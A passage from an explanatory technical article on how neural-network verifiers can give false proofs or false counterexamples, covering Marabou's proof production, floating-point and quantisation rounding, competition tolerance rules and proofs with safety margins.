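No tool gave a false proof for the simplest networks, which have only ReLUs and fully connected or convolutional layers. These networks are the most similar to Joosse's and contained 137 of the planted errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools rarely found the errors either, and a tool that times out at the 100-second limit can't give a false proof.

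The false counterexamples in the 2026 test came mostly from small numerical tolerances, especially when the limit was just below the distance to the nearest error. Some of the test's labels also depend on numerical calculations. An optimiser computed the distances for 31 queries, and the test used a numerical search for errors instead of a proof for another 22, which were about networks built from polynomials.

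Troxell and colleagues also found a bug that could have produced false proofs for detectors. One verifier, which they don't name, had a preliminary step that went through a list of alternatives joined by "or" and returned only the last result. In a false negative query with nine wrong digits, the verifier could have found an undetected error for the digit 3, found none for the digit 9, and reported that the box was safe. Joosse's nine separate queries would have avoided this bug. The developers have corrected it.

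### Asking the solver for a proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the classifier and the detector on it. An "unsatisfiable" answer leaves nothing to run.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, changed Marabou so that it records a proof as it searches. The proof is a tree that branches wherever the solver split a ReLU into cases. Each branch ends with a short list of multipliers. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding the results gives an equation that no values within the variables' limits can satisfy. Farkas' lemma (1902) guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

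The two-input example with a distance limit of 0.02 has a very small proof. The query requires h to be at least 0.1, where h = ReLU(a) and a = x₁ − x₂.

- If the ReLU is inactive, h is 0, which contradicts h ≥ 0.1.
- If it is active, h = a. Adding this to a = x₁ − x₂ gives h − x₁ + x₂ = 0. But h is at least 0.1, x₁ is at most 0.52 and x₂ is at least 0.43, so the left side is at least 0.1 − 0.52 + 0.43 = 0.01.

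A separate program, the proof checker, can confirm each step by doing a few additions. It doesn't need to search, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

Isac and colleagues tried this on the aircraft networks. Marabou answered "unsatisfiable" to 113 of 180 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends. The checker rejected 77 of these branch ends, from 16 queries. The SMT solver cvc5, which is slower but more exact, then confirmed that all 77 were contradictions, taking less than 20 seconds for each, so Marabou's answers to those 16 queries were correct despite the faulty proofs. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the queries.

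The team had to switch off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, which probably slowed the search, and the low overhead doesn't include that slowdown. The proofs also left out Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies a query before the search begins, so a mistake there would go unnoticed.

Proofs can also be large, because they grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storing a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for a small network, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies ways to shorten proofs. A method that gave every unsatisfiable query a short proof may well be impossible, because it would show that NP equals coNP, and whether they are equal is a major open question in complexity theory.

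The checker can also be wrong. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses rounded arithmetic, like the solver it checks. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving facts about them. The paper includes a proof that if the checker's core accepts a contradiction, the query is unsatisfiable.

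This is about as strong a guarantee as anyone can expect from a solver, but it still covers only exact arithmetic, and only Marabou provides it. α,β-CROWN and the other leading tools would each need their own proof mechanism.

### Rounding in the running program

Many programs store a network's values in a 32-bit format that holds about seven digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so a program that then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0. A 64-bit program gets 1, and so does a 32-bit program that subtracts before it adds the 1.

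Suppose a dishonest supplier builds a detector that raises the alarm only if this result is 1. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a perfect verifier could correctly prove that the detector misses nothing. But on the operator's 32-bit hardware, it would never raise the alarm. Unlike the attack on MIPVerify, this attack doesn't need a mistake in the verifier.

Ordinary networks rarely contain such large numbers, but rounding can still contradict a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) found inputs that violated MIPVerify's robustness claims about a network others had already trained, when standard PyTorch programs ran that network. Rounding also depends on the order of the additions, which can differ between machines, or between two runs on the same machine if many processors share the work. Strictly speaking, a proof that accounts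 for rounding is therefore valid only for one implementation.

Rounding has a larger effect in quantised networks, which store their values as small whole numbers to save memory and power. In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) studied an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, quantised to between 6 and 10 bits. They encoded every operation, including the rounding, for an SMT solver that works with bits instead of real numbers. They then checked how often Reluplex, which treats the network as exact, reached a different conclusion. The table covers the 244 images that every method finished, with limits of one or two grey levels.

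| Bits | Exact network safe, quantised one not | Quantised network safe, exact one not | Median time per bit-exact query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 18 minutes |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8 hours 58 minutes |

A proof about the exact network was thus unreliable for the 6-bit version but mostly reliable for the 10-bit version, where it was wrong for one image in each direction. The bit-exact method takes longest at higher bit widths, where it is least needed. On a larger convolutional network, it handled 6 bits but timed out at 16 hours per query with 7 or more.

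More bits don't always make a network safer. Giacobbe and colleagues note that 5/16 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 or 3/8 with one, two or three binary digits after the point. A detector that flags values above 0.3 would flag 5/16 with one digit, pass it with two and flag it again with three. An operator who changes the precision therefore has to verify the detector again.

A bit-exact query also has the advantage that its pixels are whole grey levels, so an attacker could save any counterexample in an ordinary 8-bit file. Most solutions to Joosse's queries could not be saved this way.

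### Near a boundary

The 2026 competition had to decide what counts as a valid counterexample when every program rounds slightly differently. Earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem being solved. In the two-input example with a distance limit of exactly 0.025, h can reach 0.1 but not exceed it, so the query h > 0.1 is unsatisfiable. If each input may exceed its limit by 0.0001, then (0.5251, 0.4249) is allowed, h is 0.1002 and the query is satisfiable. One tool could then prove the property while another returned a counterexample, and the organisers would have had to accept both answers.

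Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, and check the outputs against the query. If the outputs match exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that claimed a proof. If they miss by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer doesn't count against another tool's proof.

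This makes the results repeatable, but it doesn't settle which side of a boundary a very close input falls on. The reference program rounds too, so another version or processor might put the same input on the other side. The competition also treats a proof as correct if no tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can still earn points.

Such cases are fairly rare in ordinary robustness queries, because the tolerance on the outputs matters only if the classifier comes very close to a mistake without making one. Detector queries involve two boundaries, the classifier's and the detector's. The false negatives lie in the strip between them, which may be narrower than the rounding error.

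The two-input detector with a threshold of exactly 0.1 has no false negatives at any distance. At (0.53, 0.42995), where h is 0.10005, the classifier is wrong and the detector catches the error by only 0.00005. Under the competition's rule, a tool that returned this input as a false negative would still get full points. The same is true along the whole boundary, in every box it crosses. A detector's verdict depends more on rounding the more closely the detector follows the classifier's boundary.

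Some detectors also have internal thresholds. SafetyNet encodes 0.4299 as 0 and 0.4301 as 1, so a tiny rounding error can change a code value from 0 to 1, which may change the detector's answer. ReLU has no such jumps, so in a ReLU detector a small error in one neuron has only a limited effect on the next.

### Proving with a margin

Adding a safety margin to the query can account for rounding error. Suppose the running program's values never differ from the exact ones by more than δ. The solver can then check a slightly weaker condition than a false negative, which is that the wrong class comes within δ of winning and the detector's score is at most δ above its threshold. If this query is unsatisfiable, no rounding within δ can produce a false negative.

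In the two-input example, let δ be 0.001. The solver searches for an input with h ≥ 0.099 and h ≤ T + 0.001, where T is the detector's threshold. The detector with T = 0.1 now fails. One with T = 0.097 passes, but it also flags inputs with h between 0.097 and 0.1, which the classifier gets right.

This trade-off arises wherever the classifier's boundary crosses the box. To keep the margin, the detector has to flag inputs on both sides of the boundary, and the correctly classified ones are false positives. A detector could avoid both kinds of error in such a box only if the proof had no margin.

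The remaining question is how large δ should be. For a weighted sum of n terms, a standard worst-case limit on the rounding error is roughly

n × u × (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the 32-bit format. With 784 weights of average size 0.1 and pixels no brighter than 1, the error is at most about 0.004, and usually far less. By comparison, a distance limit of 0.002 can move the same neuron by 0.16. Rounding alone is therefore unlikely to explain Joosse's puzzling counts. The formula also exposes the supplier's trick, because a neuron that handles numbers in the millions gets an enormous error limit, and the proof with a margin fails.

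### When the query describes another system

The third gap is between the query and the system it is meant to describe. The system may shrink a camera image or adjust its brightness before passing it to the classifier, while the query starts from the adjusted pixels. Someone may retrain the detector after the proof. The query may also contain a mistake, such as the possible extra ReLU in one of Joosse's queries. A proof checker can't detect these problems because it only checks the proof against the query.

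The most direct remedy is to run the deployed system on every counterexample. If the classifier gets the input wrong and the detector passes it, the error is real, even if the solver or the query is faulty. This check takes seconds, though Joosse doesn't report running it on the full set of counterexamples. It would have exposed all eight false counterexamples in the test by Troxell and colleagues.

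A counterexample that fails this check shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't show that the detector is safe. In the study by Giacobbe and colleagues, 20 images were vulnerable in both the exact network and its 10-bit version. For about four of them, the attack found on the exact network didn't work on the 10-bit one, but a different attack did.

A tester can check a proof by attacking the deployed system inside the boxes that the solver declared safe. If any attack succeeds, there is a fault in the verifier, the arithmetic or the query. This check takes little effort and is worth doing, but the planted errors in SoundnessBench show that a series of failed attacks is weak evidence that the proof is right.
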